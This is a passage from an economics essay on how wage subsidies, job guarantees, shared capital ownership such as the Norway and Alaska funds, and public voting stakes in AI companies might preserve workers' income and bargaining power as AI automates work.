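Phelps's argument is strongest when employers would hire many more workers if each one cost them less. The subsidy also needs a source of money. Hoon and Phelps, in *Low-wage employment subsidies in a labor-turnover model of the “natural rate”*, find that subsidies funded by a payroll tax raise employment among workers at every level of productivity. But if AI drives wages down, a payroll tax will raise less money just as more people need the subsidy.

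### The US earned income tax credit

The largest American wage subsidy is the earned income tax credit, or EITC, which goes mostly to low-income working families with children. They claim it on their yearly tax return.

In *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, Rothstein (2009) used data on American women from the early 1990s to simulate a small expansion of the credit. Each dollar the government spent raised the after-tax income of women with children by $1.07, more than a dollar because some of them worked more. But the extra workers pushed wages down, and women without children, who competed for the same jobs and didn't get the credit, lost $0.34, leaving a total gain of $0.73.

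Rothstein compared this with a negative income tax (NIT), which pays the most to people who earn nothing. Some women would work less, so employers would have to pay more to attract staff. Each dollar of public spending would raise women's incomes by $1.39, including $0.42 for women without children. In this simulation, money that people can collect without working gives them more leverage than money that requires a job.

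The result depends on the credit drawing many people into work. Kleven (2024), in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin*, examined about 500 estimates of how expansions of the credit affected employment and found them spread evenly around zero. Employment among single mothers rose sharply after the 1993 expansion, but Kleven attributes this mostly to welfare reform and a strong economy. Schanzenbach and Strain, in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, studied every federal expansion since 1975 and concluded that the credit does bring people into work.

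If Kleven is right, *S* is close to zero and workers keep nearly all of the credit. The credit would then be a better way to support incomes than Rothstein feared, but a worse way to create jobs. If Schanzenbach and Strain are right, employers probably capture part of the credit. Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* points out that a minimum wage can limit how much they capture, because employers can't cut pay below it. But a minimum wage above the price of AI would give employers a reason to automate.

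### Sweden's payroll tax cut for young workers

Swedish employers pay a payroll tax of about 31% on wages. In 2007 the government cut it to 21.3% for workers aged 19 to 25, and in 2009 it cut the rate to 15.5% and included 26-year-olds. Together, the cuts reduced the monthly cost of employing a young worker who earned 20,000 kronor from about 26,280 kronor to 23,100, or by 12%.

Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, used records covering the whole population to compare workers just young enough to qualify for the tax cut with slightly older ones. The younger workers' wages did not rise relative to those of the older workers, although standard theory predicts that they would rise until they had absorbed most of the cut. The younger workers' employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points because they had become cheaper to employ.

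Saez and colleagues then compared companies where young people received a large share of the payroll with companies where they received a moderate share. The tax cut reduced labor costs by about 2.4% more at the companies with many young workers. Those companies grew faster, made higher profits, and raised everyone's pay. The wages of older employees who had never qualified for the cut grew by about 2.6% more than those of similar employees at the other companies.

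So companies shared the tax cut with their whole staff, perhaps because of union bargaining or because employees would have resented unequal raises. Both explanations depend on companies needing their staff's cooperation. A company that could easily replace its staff with AI would have less reason to share a tax cut with them.

The Swedish parliament passed the tax cut as a permanent measure but began repealing it in 2015. By June 2016, employers were again paying the full rate for young workers.

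### Short-time work in Italy

When an Italian company runs into trouble, it can cut its employees' hours and have the state replace about 80% of the pay they lose, up to a monthly limit. An employee who normally works 40 hours at €15 earns €600 a week. If her employer cuts her to 24 hours, it pays her €360 and the state adds €192, so she keeps her job and 92% of her pay.

*Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) examines how this worked after the 2008 financial crisis. Rules from the 1970s made some companies eligible and excluded others in the same narrow industry, and only companies with more than 15 employees could apply. The study used these differences to estimate what would have happened without the scheme. Companies that used it cut hours per employee by 40%, but employed roughly 40% more people than they otherwise would have. Hourly wages didn't change.

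Many of those jobs didn't last. Companies in the least productive quarter were almost four times as likely to use the scheme as those in the most productive quarter. Three years later, workers kept on by these less productive companies were doing no better than workers laid off by similar companies. Workers at highly productive companies did benefit in the long run. The scheme also slowed hiring at companies that didn't use it, because it kept people from moving to them. Even so, Giupponi and Landais calculate that Italian unemployment would have been almost 2 percentage points higher during the recession without it.

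The scheme suits a temporary fall in demand, after which the employer will need its staff again. AI is more like the permanent shocks that the scheme handled badly. If a company cuts an accountant's hours because AI does half her work, those hours probably won't come back. According to Bocconi University, Giupponi has suggested making companies pay part of the cost, so that only companies with good prospects would apply. That would save public money but exclude many of the workers most at risk from AI.

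### Wage insurance for displaced Americans

A federal program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or older. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, according to The Century Foundation's *Improving Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Someone who had earned $48,000 and took a job at $40,000 would get $4,000 a year.

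Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used census records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Some disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so they made the same comparison among workers whose employers' layoffs had not qualified for the program, and subtracted that difference from the first.

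Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The gap closed by the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned about $18,000 more in total, or 26%, not counting the insurance payments. They earned more mainly because they found work sooner. Lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue more than covered the program's cost. Hyman and colleagues caution that a much larger program could have different effects, since the people it helped might take jobs that others would have gotten.

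Wage insurance could weaken workers' bargaining power, because it makes them more willing to accept low pay. The model Hyman and colleagues use to explain their results predicts this, but they found no evidence that eligible workers ended up in worse-paid jobs.

These workers could find other jobs because trade had eliminated only some kinds of work. If AI eliminated someone's office job and also lowered pay in the other jobs she could do, the program would cover half of a much larger loss, and only for two years. Congress let the program's authorization expire in 2022 even though it pays for itself.

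### The rising cost of a $30 wage

When AI can do a worker's job for $20 an hour, the government has to add about $10 to keep her wage at $30. The cheaper AI gets, the more it has to add:

| Cost of AI per hour | Subsidy per hour | Share of her pay from the government | Yearly cost per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | 33% | $20 billion |
| $10 | $20 | 67% | $40 billion |
| $5 | $25 | 83% | $50 billion |
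| $2 | $28 | 93% | $56 billion |

The subsidy can never exceed $30 an hour, whereas the tax rate needed to keep AI as expensive as a person has no limit. But the number of people who need the subsidy could grow very large. Subsidizing 80 million people, about half the US workforce, at $28 an hour would cost almost $4.5 trillion a year, most of what the federal government collects.

Nearly all of this money would reach the workers. If employers can buy as much AI as they like at $2 an hour, they will hire anyone who costs less and nobody who costs more. *D* is then very large, so the employers' share of the subsidy is close to zero. For the same reason, replaceable workers can't raise their pay by becoming scarce. In Jackson and Kanik's model, these workers' wages follow the price of AI however many of them there are. The advantage that Rothstein found for payments without a work requirement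 would also mostly disappear, because an employer whose staff quit would use AI instead of raising wages.

The subsidy preserves the worker's income but not her leverage. If she walks out when AI costs $2 an hour, her employer can spend her $2 wage on AI instead, while she loses $30 an hour, $28 of it public money. The employer could use this to demand unpaid overtime or leave unsafe conditions unfixed. She is safer if she can take the subsidy to any employer, as with the EITC, than if she gets it only by staying where she is, as with short-time work.

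Most of her pay now depends on the legislature, and she can't put much pressure on legislators by threatening to stop work that AI would do for $2.

### When a subsidy preserves leverage

A subsidy, like a tax on automation, protects workers' leverage most when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, especially if the AI would take a long time to install. For example, a city with 2,000 bus drivers might find that driverless buses would cost a little less. If a small subsidy persuades the city to keep its drivers, the city has no reason to prepare a driverless fleet. A strike will still stop the buses, because the city can't buy and test that fleet in a week. Call-center workers gain much less, because their employer may be able to switch to AI within days of a strike.

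How long this lasts depends on how fast the price of AI falls and how much the government will spend. A government willing to pay up to $15 an hour can keep the $30 wage until the price of AI falls to $15. Starting from $20, that takes almost three years if the price falls by 10% a year, but five months if it halves every year. Like job protection, a three-year delay mostly helps people close to retirement, but it could also give a union time to negotiate a pension fund while it can still strike.

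A government could also shift the cost to companies. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes a rule that would require companies to hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit, or pay a penalty. If the penalty were $50,000 a year for each missing worker, a company would pay someone up to $50,000 a year even if she produced nothing. The penalty would raise the most that workers could demand, and cheaper AI wouldn't weaken that effect. But unless the required jobs outnumbered the people who wanted them, applicants would compete and pay would fall well below the penalty.

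### Whether to keep paying people to work

Korinek and Juelfs think governments should eventually stop encouraging people to work. They ask how a planner trying to maximize total well-being would divide work and income. As machines produce more and human work becomes less valuable, the planner would let people stop working, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Today's welfare systems often push the least productive people into jobs instead.

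For example, suppose the $30 worker values an hour of free time at $12. When AI can do an hour of her work for $2, the government pays $28 of her wage. If it gave her the $28 without requiring her to work, she would have the money plus an hour worth $12 to her, a total of $40 instead of $30. The government would spend the same amount, and her employer would spend $2 on AI instead of on her. Paying her to work makes sense only if the work is worth at least $10 an hour to her or to other people, apart from what it produces.

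In Korinek and Juelfs's model, people who enjoy their work enough to do it for nothing keep working. Korinek and Juelfs accept that subsidies make sense if work benefits society in ways that employers ignore, such as by creating friendships or political stability, or if people underestimate how much they would miss working. But they expect society could find better ways to provide these benefits. They point out that people who lose their jobs tend to become less happy and less healthy, while people who retire tend to become happier. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the circumstances in which people stop working.

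Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that governments should firmly support work. He points to a great deal of useful work that nobody does because nobody pays for it. American schools have one psychologist for every 1,127 students. Only about 1.5 million trained support workers serve the 8 to 16 million Americans with developmental disabilities, and about 40% of these workers leave within a year, largely because of low pay.

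Sperling would use revenue from AI to fund or partly subsidize 20 million jobs like these at $75,000 each. That would cost up to $1.5 trillion a year, compared with more than $3 trillion for proposals for a universal basic income. His plan is a much larger version of the jobs program that Casar's AI tax bill would run through a Work Protection Administration. Sperling doesn't expect every displaced programmer to become a care worker, and he also wants wage insurance for workers of all ages, regardless of why they lost their jobs.

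The disagreement is partly about which jobs will be left. If people still need human carers and teachers, that work is worth far more than $2 an hour, and Korinek and Juelfs would not object to paying for it. The two sides conflict over jobs that exist only to keep people busy.

If automation weakens people's influence over their government, that is a reason to subsidize work as well as to tax AI, though neither side develops this argument. But a government doesn't need people to do work that a machine can do for $2, so the jobs that need the largest subsidies protect political freedom the least. Sperling's care jobs are more promising, because a government would face many angry families if the carers went on strike.

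### Two job guarantees

Marienthal, a factory settlement in the Austrian village of Gramatneusiedl, became famous in the 1930s when sociologists described how its residents did less after the textile mill closed, even borrowing fewer library books despite having more free time. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every Gramatneusiedl resident who had been out of work for more than a year. Residents who chose to participate took a short course, then either got help finding a subsidized private-sector job or joined a social enterprise that did work such as carpentry and gardening.

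To evaluate the program, the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 people to start in October or four months later, and compared the village with similar towns. Participants became more financially secure, had more social contact and more structured days, and felt more valued. Their physical health didn't change. Long-term unemployment in the village fell sharply. The program cost about €30,000 per person per year, roughly what Austria spends on an unemployed person.

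The experiment supports Sperling's view that jobs can give people more than money, at least people who have been unemployed for a long time in a society where most others work. It doesn't refute Korinek and Juelfs, because the participants' incomes also rose and nobody in the study received the same money without a job. People waiting to start already felt more respected and included, so some of the benefit came from knowing they would get a job. The experiment also can't show how people would feel if almost none of their neighbors worked.

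India offers better evidence about bargaining power. A 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid public work a year, but many people struggled to get the work or were paid late. When the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a better payment system, it randomly chose which areas would get it first. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that the improvement raised poor households' earnings by about 14%, and that most of the gain came from private employers. Laborers could hold out for higher wages because they had a reliable alternative.

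Farmers had long complained that India's job guarantee made labor expensive. In December 2025 parliament replaced it with a program that promises 125 days of work but suspends public work for up to 60 days a year around sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find enough labor. Farmers need laborers most in those weeks, so the suspension removes the alternative of public work when it would give laborers the most leverage. Even without the suspension, the guarantee could raise farm wages only while farmers needed people. If a machine could harvest the crop for less than the public wage, farmers would buy the machine, and laborers would have only the public job.

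## Income from shared ownership of capital

Capital means assets that earn money, such as company shares, buildings and machines. Its owners get paid whether or not they work, whereas people can get a wage subsidy only while they have a job. When an employer replaces a worker with AI, part of her old wage pays for the AI, part may reach customers as lower prices, and the rest goes to the company's owners. If she owned enough capital, she could live on a share of those gains.

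Most people own too little capital to live on the income from it. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 10% of American households held nearly 90% of all shares and mutual funds in 2025, while the poorer half held about 1%. The poorer half held about 2.5% of all household wealth, an average of roughly $68,000 per household, much of it in homes and cars. Even if these households could invest all of it and spend 4% a year, each would get an average of only about $2,700 a year.

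### When wages stop keeping up with automation

Workers who own nothing can still gain from automation if it raises output fast enough. The average wage is

*w* = *s* × *y*

where *s* is labor's share of income and *y* is output per worker. If automation cuts labor's share from 60% to 50% but raises output per worker by 30%, wages rise by about 8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an MIT working paper, estimates that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. It also finds that further automation should raise wages in all twelve of the industrialized countries it covers. But wages peak at a certain labor share, and automation beyond that point lowers them.

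A simple model shows why. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person. Then

ln *w* = *a* × ln(*k*(1 − *a*)/*a*)

where *w* is the wage relative to what people would earn without machines, *a* is the share of tasks that machines do, and *k* is the number of machines per worker. Automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Later, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model, crowding into the remaining tasks lowers them. The table assumes ten machines per worker and a wage of $60,000 when machines do half the tasks. The average stake is the total income from capital divided by the number of workers.

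| Tasks machines do | Wage | Average capital income per worker | Total income with a tenth of the average stake | Total income with half the average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $56,000 | $37,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 | $90,000 |
| 60% | $59,000 | $89,000 | $68,000 | $104,000 |
| 70% | $53,000 | $123,000 | $65,000 | $114,000 |
| 80% | $39,000 | $158,000 | $55,000 | $118,000 |
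| 90% | $21,000 | $188,000 | $40,000 | $115,000 |

Up to about 60% automation, wages hold up and savings are a useful supplement. Above that level, whether people gain or lose depends on how much capital they own. As automation rises from 50% to 90%, a worker with half the average capital stake becomes much better off, while a worker with a tenth of the average stake loses 40% of her income.

Building more machines can delay the fall in wages. With forty machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 80% automation would be about $120,000. But once machines can do every task, a worker is worth no more to an employer than one extra machine, and the wage drops to about $19,000 however many machines there are. The model treats all workers as identical and ignores the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so it can't predict when wages will peak.

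### Four ways to spread ownership

| | Who owns the assets | Who gets the income | What happens if you lose your job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee shares | The employees of one company, often through a trust | Those employees | You earn no new shares and may have to sell the ones you have |
| Individual accounts | Each account holder | The account holder, often only after retirement | You keep the account but may have to stop paying in |
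| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The government, which spends it on services | Nothing changes |
| Citizens' dividend | Usually a state fund | Every resident, in cash | You still get the payment |

A sovereign wealth fund can pay a citizens' dividend, as Alaska's does, but most don't.

### Owning the machine that replaces you

In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, the economist Richard Freeman imagines a robot that can do a worker's job and earn the same pay. A worker who owns the robot keeps the income and has free days, but if someone else owns it, that person collects the worker's old pay while the worker looks for a job that pays less. Freeman argues that workers should own capital instead of relying on governments to redistribute income, because tight budgets and aging populations limit what most governments can do.

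In that essay Freeman thought employee ownership had the most potential. It can take the form of a trust, like the one that owns all of the British retailer John Lewis on behalf of its staff. Many American companies instead have an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), which buys company shares and holds them for employees until they leave or retire. According to Freeman's *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018), about a fifth of private-sector workers in the United States owned shares in their employer in 2014. The average stake was about $45,000 but the median was $10,000, because managers and highly paid professionals owned much more than other employees.

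Employee ownership seems to make jobs somewhat safer. In surveys between 2002 and 2014, 2.3% of workers who owned shares in their employer had been laid off, compared with 9.9% of workers at companies without employee ownership. But companies that choose employee ownership may be better run anyway, and Freeman expects smaller benefits at companies that adopt it only for a tax break.

Employee shares have a serious weakness as protection against AI, because the workers it replaces may get none of the gains. Suppose a company's employees own a fifth of its shares, about the average for companies with ESOPs in 2015, and it replaces an employee paid $60,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000. Of the $40,000 the company saves each year, $8,000 goes to employees as shareholders, but all of that may go to those who kept their jobs. The replaced employee forfeits any shares she hasn't worked long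 enough to keep, and many plans turn a departing employee's shares into cash, so her stake stops growing just as the company begins to profit from replacing her.

Even if she kept the median stake of $10,000, a 4% payout would give her only $400 a year. At that rate, she would need a stake of $1.5 million to replace her pay. She could also lose her job and her savings together if the company failed. Because of this risk, workers should keep no more than 10% to 15% of their assets in their employer's shares, according to one estimate that Freeman cites.

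By 2018 Freeman had concluded that extending employee ownership and profit-sharing to more workers might add only about 5% to the median income, so workers would also need a stake in the whole economy through pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

### Accounts for workers and children

An individual account spreads a worker's money across many companies, and she keeps the account if she loses her job. In Sweden, workers must put 2.5% of their pay into investment funds on top of the ordinary public pension. But a translator who loses her job at 40 stops paying in and can't withdraw the money until retirement age. Workers' pension savings also don't necessarily keep growing as a share of the economy. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that American workers would own at least half of all company shares by 1985, mostly through pension funds. According to Freeman, their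 share leveled off a little above 35%.

The United States created investment accounts for children in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, the same law that restored the full write-off for equipment. The government deposits $1,000 for each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and generally nobody can withdraw it until the year the child turns 18.

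If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 will grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. A 4% annual payout would then be $96. If the child's family adds $5,000 every year, the account will reach about $143,000, and the same payout rate would provide about $5,700 a year. So the accounts will give every eligible child some capital, but they could widen the gap between rich and poor children.

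### Norway's oil fund

Norway has the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. It began putting its surplus oil revenue into the fund in 1996 and invests the money entirely abroad. On September 30, 2026, the fund held 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.5 trillion, or $440,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

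Norway's sovereign wealth fund helps finance the government rather than paying citizens directly. Under a rule that Norway's main parties have long supported, the government can spend about 3% of the fund in an average year, which is now around 660 billion kroner, or $13,000 per person. The money covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, and taxes cover most of the rest. The limit is below the fund's average return of 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. This caution makes sense because the fund's value can swing sharply. It fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the government can spend in a year.

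An American fund of the same size per person would hold about $150 trillion, but a 4% payout would replace only a little more than a third of what American employees earn.

### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska also has an oil fund, but it pays some of the money directly to residents. Voters created the fund in 1976, after legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million, and the state has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children, can usually claim the dividend.

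The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $124,000 per resident. Each year the state can draw 5% of the fund's average value over five years. In the 2026 fiscal year it drew $3.8 billion, or roughly $5,100 per resident, but most of this paid for public services. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so the fund supplies more than 60% of its general budget.

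For more than three decades, a formula based on the fund's recent returns determined the dividend. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker's veto cut dividend funding from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each resident got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" like any other program, as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017).

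The formula is still law, but legislators have ignored it ever since. In 2026 it would have paid about $3,800 per person and cost nearly $2.5 billion, according to *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026). Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time, the Juneau Independent reports. The state instead paid $1,200, of which $200 came from unexpected oil revenue. The other $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest ever after inflation (Sabbatini, 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). A family of four received about $10,400 less than the formula would have paid.

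Dividends have sometimes been larger. In 2022, when oil prices were high, residents received about $3,200, and the House came within one vote of approving $3,850, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK’d with $3,200 payout*. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

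The Alaska Permanent Fund has done better than its dividend because the state constitution forbids the government to spend the fund's principal. Legislators can still let inflation erode the principal, and in fiscal year 2026 they didn't approve the transfer of about $1.5 billion that would have protected it.

### Whether the dividend stops people from working

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, studied whether the dividend makes Alaskans work less. Nearly everyone in Alaska gets it, leaving no good comparison group within the state, so they compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its employment, industries and population before 1982. If the two then diverged, the dividend was probably a cause. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the comparison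 for other states and years in which no dividend began.

Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the yearly dividend Alaska pays residents from its Permanent Fund had no effect on the share of people with a job. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have cut their hours because they could afford to, but others may have been new workers who took part-time jobs, and the data can't separate the two.

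Studies of lottery winners suggest that Alaska's dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. It didn't, and Jones and Marinescu think this is because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Earlier research on spending implies that this would have added about 1 percentage point to employment. In support of this explanation, employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but hardly changed in those that serve local customers.

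The result suggests that a modest dividend does not make people stop working. It is weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, since the average family received only about $3,900 a year. If AI served most customers, spending the dividend would create few jobs to offset the hours people stopped working.

### A fund large enough to replace American wages

Several people in Washington and the AI industry want the American public to share in AI's gains. OpenAI has suggested a voluntary "public wealth fund," and President Trump has talked about a government stake, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies, which would give the public some of the companies' revenue but no ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of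 the largest AI companies for a fund intended to be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give each American just over $1,000, and the total would equal about 2% of US employees' annual earnings.

Replacing all their pay would take a much larger fund. The size needed is

*F* = *W* / *p*

where *W* is yearly pay and *p* is the share of the fund paid out each year. American employees earn roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. At a 4% payout, the fund would need $400 trillion, more than twice the total wealth of American households, which was about $180 trillion in late 2025. Replacing only what workers keep after tax would take about $300 trillion, but the government would then have to find other revenue.

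The country couldn't save that much in time. If it put $1 trillion a year into a fund, earned 4.3% a year after inflation, as Norway's fund has, and reinvested all the returns, it would have about $31 trillion after twenty years. An annual payout of 4% would then be about $3,600 per person.

Higher returns would reduce the size of the fund needed. If AI made capital productive enough for the fund to pay 8% a year, it would need $200 trillion. The effect of faster growth depends on what people want from the fund. If they want only today's living standards, growth makes the target easier to reach. Household wealth would take about 40 years to grow from $180 trillion to $400 trillion at 2% a year, but a little over 8 years at 10%.

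If people want their payments to keep up with the economy, the fund can pay out only

*p* = *r* − *g*

where *r* is its return and *g* is the economy's growth rate. A fund that earns 6% while the economy grows by 2% can pay out 4%. If AI raised both figures by 5 percentage points, it could still pay out only 4%. If AI raised growth more than returns, the payout would have to fall.

The $400 trillion figure also holds only if capital keeps earning what it does now. If automation eliminated wages while output stayed the same, the $16 trillion would go to the owners of capital. After allowing for worn-out equipment and taxes on sales and property, the public would need to own about two-thirds of the country's capital to get that money back. If automation also doubled output, owning a third would be enough.

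The share of capital that people own matters more than a fund's current dollar value. A fund that held a third of every company would pay little now but much more as machines took over people's work. A fund of AI companies alone would be riskier, because competition could erode their profits, or a rival the fund doesn't own could overtake them.

### What capital income lets people refuse

The more income workers get from capital, the better a job has to be before they will accept it. Alaska's 2026 dividend is about a week's pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year. If a fund as large per person as Norway's paid out 4% a year, each person would get $17,500, and a couple could live modestly on their two payments indefinitely. They could turn down unsafe or badly paid work, or stay on strike for months. As long as employers still need people, payouts that large would probably give workers more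 bargaining power than any subsidy tied to a job.

Income from shared ownership of capital would not make employers need workers. As shareholders, workers could sell or vote their shares, but few would own enough to influence a company alone.

A citizens' dividend gives people even less leverage over the state that pays it. When Alaska's legislators cut the dividend, residents had no state income tax to withhold in protest. They could vote, and larger payments in election years suggest voting had some effect, but legislators still paid less than a third of the formula amount in 2026. A dividend from AI profits could also turn some voters against regulating AI, as could the jobs funded by Casar's AI tax.

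Governments find it harder to take assets that people own individually, but they sometimes do. Argentina nationalized its private pension accounts in 2008, and Poland took over about half the money in its private pension funds in 2014. In both countries, people received claims on the public pension system in exchange, so a government promise replaced assets they had owned.

A constitution offers stronger protection, as the survival of the principal of Alaska's fund shows. Alaskans could protect the dividend in the same way, but an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature before it goes to voters. Since the 2017 ruling, legislators have not agreed to give up control of the money.

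## Votes and board seats for the public

A citizens' dividend gives people some of companies' profits but no say in what those companies do. An ordinary share gives its holder both part of any profit the company pays out and a vote on who joins the board, which hires the chief executive and approves major decisions. If the public held enough votes in AI companies, it could block some of their decisions without anyone going on strike.

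### Shares that separate profits from votes

A company can separate voting rights from rights to profits by issuing different classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 shares with one vote each. The founder gets 10% of the profits but has 53% of the votes.

This arrangement has become common. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A public fund that simply bought shares on the market might therefore get much less influence than the size of its investment suggests.

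Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has five classes of stock, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Main holders | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
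| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Even an investor who bought every Class A share could not outvote the founders' single Class F share. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. But if most of the founders can't agree, the votes of their share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

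The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A trust elects the other four. Its trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company, a stake worth more than $200 billion, but has no general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

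Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund holds Class N shares, which can pay for good causes but don't give anyone outside the company a say in how it develops or sells AI.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill intended to give the public votes as well as profits. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centers, advanced robots, or chips and other computing equipment for AI. Selling a model would count only if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year.

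Companies would pay in new shares rather than cash until the government owned half of every class of their stock. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the center-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

This tax would continue in a smaller form, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company that later issued more shares, including shares for its employees, to give the fund an equal number. A company that underpaid would owe enough stock to bring the government's stake to 60%.

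The bill would give companies that also do other kinds of business 90 days to separate their AI operations, while AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s. Read literally, the bill would also make Amazon give up its stake in Anthropic, because no company in another line of business could hold shares in an AI company.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would pay each American just over $1,000 a year, assuming it can pay out 5% of its value. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Large American companies typically pay out a little over 1% of their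 market value each year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay any dividends, according to Mowshowitz. Congress would also decide each year how to spend the money, so the payments would be no safer than Alaska's.

### Who would cast the public's votes

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners, and the Senate would confirm them. The president would have to pick four of them, including the chair and the labor representative, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader, and the other three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House.

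The minority party would only be consulted, and on just five of the seven seats, although Sanders's office describes the candidates as "bipartisan." No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has repeatedly weakened such protections since 2020, so a president might be able to fire them anyway.

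The commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Its board representatives could pursue these goals at the expense of profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a merger but couldn't approve one alone. It would often have more power than that, because many shareholders don't vote. If the fund cast all its 100 votes and other investors cast only 80 of their 100, the fund would have 56% of the votes cast. It could then win most contested elections for directors at a company with one class of shares.

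At Anthropic, the fund would get half of the Class A votes and a second Class F share. Together, these would give it half of the general vote. It would also get a second Class T share, so if the fund and the trust disagreed about the four directors that Class T elects, neither could outvote the other. The bill has no rule for breaking the tie.

Executives decide on layoffs and which products to sell, and directors can overrule them. Shareholders don't usually vote on these decisions, so workers would benefit more from board seats than from shareholder votes.

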